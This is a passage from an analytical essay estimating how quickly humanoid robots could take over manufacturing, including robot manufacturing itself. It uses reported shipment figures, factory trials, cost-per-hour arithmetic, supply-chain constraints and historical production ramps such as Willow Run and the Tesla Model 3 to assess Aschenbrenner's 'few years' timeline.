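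Xiaomi's results improved quickly. In March its robot failed about once every 13 minutes. By July the company claimed 98 per cent success, which would mean about one failure an hour at the same speed. TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) notes that the figure applied only to some tasks. In November two of its humanoids sorted flexible console covers for a full shift. They stopped twice to recharge, and a wheeled robot picked up a panel that one of them had dropped, according to The Insider's *Человекоподобные роботы Xiaomi впервые отработали восьмичасовую смену на автозаводе компании*. Xiaomi said the robots met the workstation's daily quota, but did not say how many covers that was or whether people intervened.

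Robots do much worse in places that nobody has prepared for them. Figure reported in September 2026 that its robots completed 56 per cent of their attempts at chores such as making beds in 30 homes they hadn't seen before. Robots would have prepared workspaces in the first robot factories, but not on the building sites for the next ones.

### What an hour of robot work costs

Prices for humanoid robots vary widely. The company 1X is taking orders for its home robot NEO at $20,000, and the robot will still need a remote human expert for harder chores. Musk has suggested a price of about $20,000 for Optimus, but iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana* describes that figure as unconfirmed. Centrum.cz cites a study by the consultancy NEXERY that puts a humanoid system at 2.2 to 4.9 million Czech crowns, or very roughly $100,000 to $230,000.

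A buyer cares more about the cost of replacing an hour of human work:

cost per worker-hour = price / (working life in hours × speed relative to a person)

The ZhaoFeng robots load parts at about 40 per cent of a skilled worker's speed. If a $100,000 robot works at that speed and lasts 5,000 hours, doing an hour of a skilled worker's work costs $50 before repairs and electricity. If it lasts 20,000 hours, the cost falls to $12.50, the same as if the robot's price had fallen to $25,000.

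NEXERY expects the price of a system to fall to about 1.3 million crowns (about $60,000) by the end of the decade, and expects systems to pay for themselves within a year where labour is a large part of the cost. At ZhaoFeng's speed, a robot working 6,000 hours a year would save 2,400 hours of labour, so to pay for itself in a year it would have to replace workers who cost at least $25 an hour. That labour cost is realistic in Germany or the United States, but much less so in most Chinese factories. No company has yet published evidence that a humanoid on a production line has paid for itself.

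### How many humanoids there are

Chinese companies shipped 14,400 humanoids in 2025, about 80% of the world total, according to a Xinhua figure in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That implies about 18,000 worldwide. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026 and expects more than 50,000 for the year, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026).

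Counterpoint counts over 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of the year. Smart Analytics Global counts roughly 19,100, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). People in the industry disagree about what to count. Unitree, which makes mostly two-legged robots, objects to including machines with a human-like torso on wheels, which AgiBot sells. But both research firms find that shipments at least tripled in a year.

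Few of these robots work in manufacturing. According to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), Counterpoint found that a third of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment and 27 per cent to research and producing training data. Manufacturing took 12.8 per cent, or about 2,800 robots. By comparison, companies installed more than 600,000 ordinary industrial robots in all of 2025. Smart Analytics Global says more than 70 per cent of the humanoids went to "industrial and commercial" uses, but that category may include shops and tourist guides. Counterpoint's Ethan Qi says factory and warehouse use is still at the proof-of-concept stage, and he expects clearer growth in the first half of 2027.

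Smart Analytics Global expects half a million humanoids a year by 2030, which means growth of about 70 per cent a year from its 2026 estimate of 60,000. If that is right, a fairly large industry would exist by the time Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, and it would have started without help from automated researchers.

### Making the parts

Robots that only assembled bought parts would soon run out of them, so robots would also have to make the parts, the machines that make the parts, and the buildings.

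A humanoid has dozens of powered joints. A typical joint contains an electric motor with strong magnets, a gearbox that turns the motor's fast spin into slow, forceful movement, bearings, a position sensor and a small circuit board. The gears and bearings need hard steel ground to within a few thousandths of a millimetre, which takes furnaces, grinding machines and measuring instruments. Those machines also contain motors, gears and bearings. This partly supports Aschenbrenner's argument, because factories that could make joints could also supply much of what the machine tools need.

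A few suppliers dominate some of these parts. China makes about nine-tenths of the strongest permanent magnets. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for several of the rare-earth metals used in them, and Musk said at the time that this affected Optimus. The Japanese company Harmonic Drive Systems long led the market for the compact gears used in many robot joints, though Chinese competitors have grown. According to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026), Tesla calls Optimus the hardest product it has ever had to scale up, because no supply chain for humanoids existed. Musk says that production will go only as fast as the slowest of the robot's 10,000 parts.

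Chips are the hardest part of a robot for other robots to make, but also the easiest to leave to human workers at first. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on specialist suppliers. TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024. But a robot needs only a few advanced chips, and data centres already use millions a year, so robot makers could keep buying chips from plants with human staff long after robots had taken over the metalwork.

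Humans may also keep doing some of the work in between. City News Service expects humanoids to need at least eight more years, until 2034 or later, before they can do wiring, welding, painting and polishing in car production. A robot factory needs most of those skills too. The forecast presumably doesn't account for superintelligence, so it is better evidence of how hard the work is than of when robots will be able to do it.

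American policy makes the industrial explosion harder to start. The Federal Communications Commission banned imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots in July 2026, according to The Insider. If the United States reaches superintelligence first, as Aschenbrenner hopes, it will have to build the first generation of robots largely at home unless it lifts the ban.

### How fast robots could replace themselves

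Robots can multiply only if each one does more work in its lifetime than it takes to make a replacement. Suppose making a robot and its parts takes 1,000 hours of human labour. This is a guess, though a price of $20,000 couldn't pay for much more than 800 hours at $25 an hour. At ZhaoFeng's speed, a robot would need 2,500 hours to do the same work, or about four months at 20 hours a day. A robot that lasted 10,000 hours could make four others, but if robots wore out after 2,000 hours, their number would shrink unless people made more.

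The robots at BMW ran for about 1,250 hours in total before Figure retired them for a newer model, and the ZhaoFeng robots ran for about 1,000 hours in total. So neither trial shows that a humanoid could last long enough to replace itself, even in the easiest jobs.

If robots were durable enough, their own labour probably wouldn't be the slowest part of the cycle. Four months is much shorter than the year or more that Forethought estimates a set of factories would need to reproduce itself, because that estimate includes the machine tools and buildings. Making 500,000 robots a year would take 500 million hours of human labour on the same guess. About 210,000 robots working 6,000 hours a year at ZhaoFeng's speed could supply that, and the factories would make that many robots in five months. There would soon be enough robots, so the difficulty would be getting ones that could do every job along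 the way.

### Whether a few years is enough

Ford's Willow Run bomber plant gives some idea of how long the first large run would take. Ford started building the plant in the spring of 1941, finished its first complete aircraft there in the autumn of 1942 and was making about one an hour in 1944. That took three years in wartime, even though Ford knew mass production better than almost anyone and was working from another firm's design. If superintelligent managers could work five times faster, as Kokotajlo guesses, the same process would take about seven months. But new machine tools would still have to arrive, and faults in the first robots would still take time to appear.

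Tesla's Model 3 is a closer comparison. Production began in July 2017, and Tesla aimed for 5,000 cars a week by the end of that year. It reached that rate at the end of June 2018, so a ramp planned for about six months took twelve. Musk admitted that one of the mistakes was automating too much.

Tesla now has the harder goal of making 20,000 Optimus robots a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). That would be about a million a year, or some 20 times what the whole industry is likely to ship in 2026. If the ramp took twice as long as planned, as it did with the Model 3, Tesla would get there in early 2029. It stopped making its Model S and Model X cars in Fremont, California, in May 2026, converted the line, and announced the first production-quality Optimus robots on 21 October. Tesla hasn't said how many it has made. The first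 ones will practise tasks to produce training data, and Musk doesn't expect to supply other companies until about the end of 2027. Other makers are expanding on a smaller scale. Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that the Chinese company UBTECH opened a plant in September with a planned capacity of more than 10,000 robots a year.

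If this expansion continues while robots are still bad at most jobs, much of the first production run will already be finished when someone solves the learning problem. Companies would then need perhaps one or two years to test the robots in new jobs, fix the parts that wore out and put the robots to work in the robot factories. If buyers lose interest first, companies will have to build up production almost from scratch. Judging by Willow Run, that would take about three years, plus a year or so of testing that couldn't overlap with it.

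Once the learning problem is solved, it would therefore probably take one to four years for robots to do most of the work of making robots. Aschenbrenner's "few years" is reasonable for that stage, but he also meant it to cover solving the learning problem, which leaves little spare time if the robot industry stalls. A few years is probably too short for robots to take over the whole chain, including mines, machine tools and chip plants. At the pace of the Arizona plant, building a single generation of chip factories would take all of that time. The industrial explosion could begin before robots take over the whole chain, with people still running the plants that robots couldn't, but it could grow only as fast as those people could supply it.
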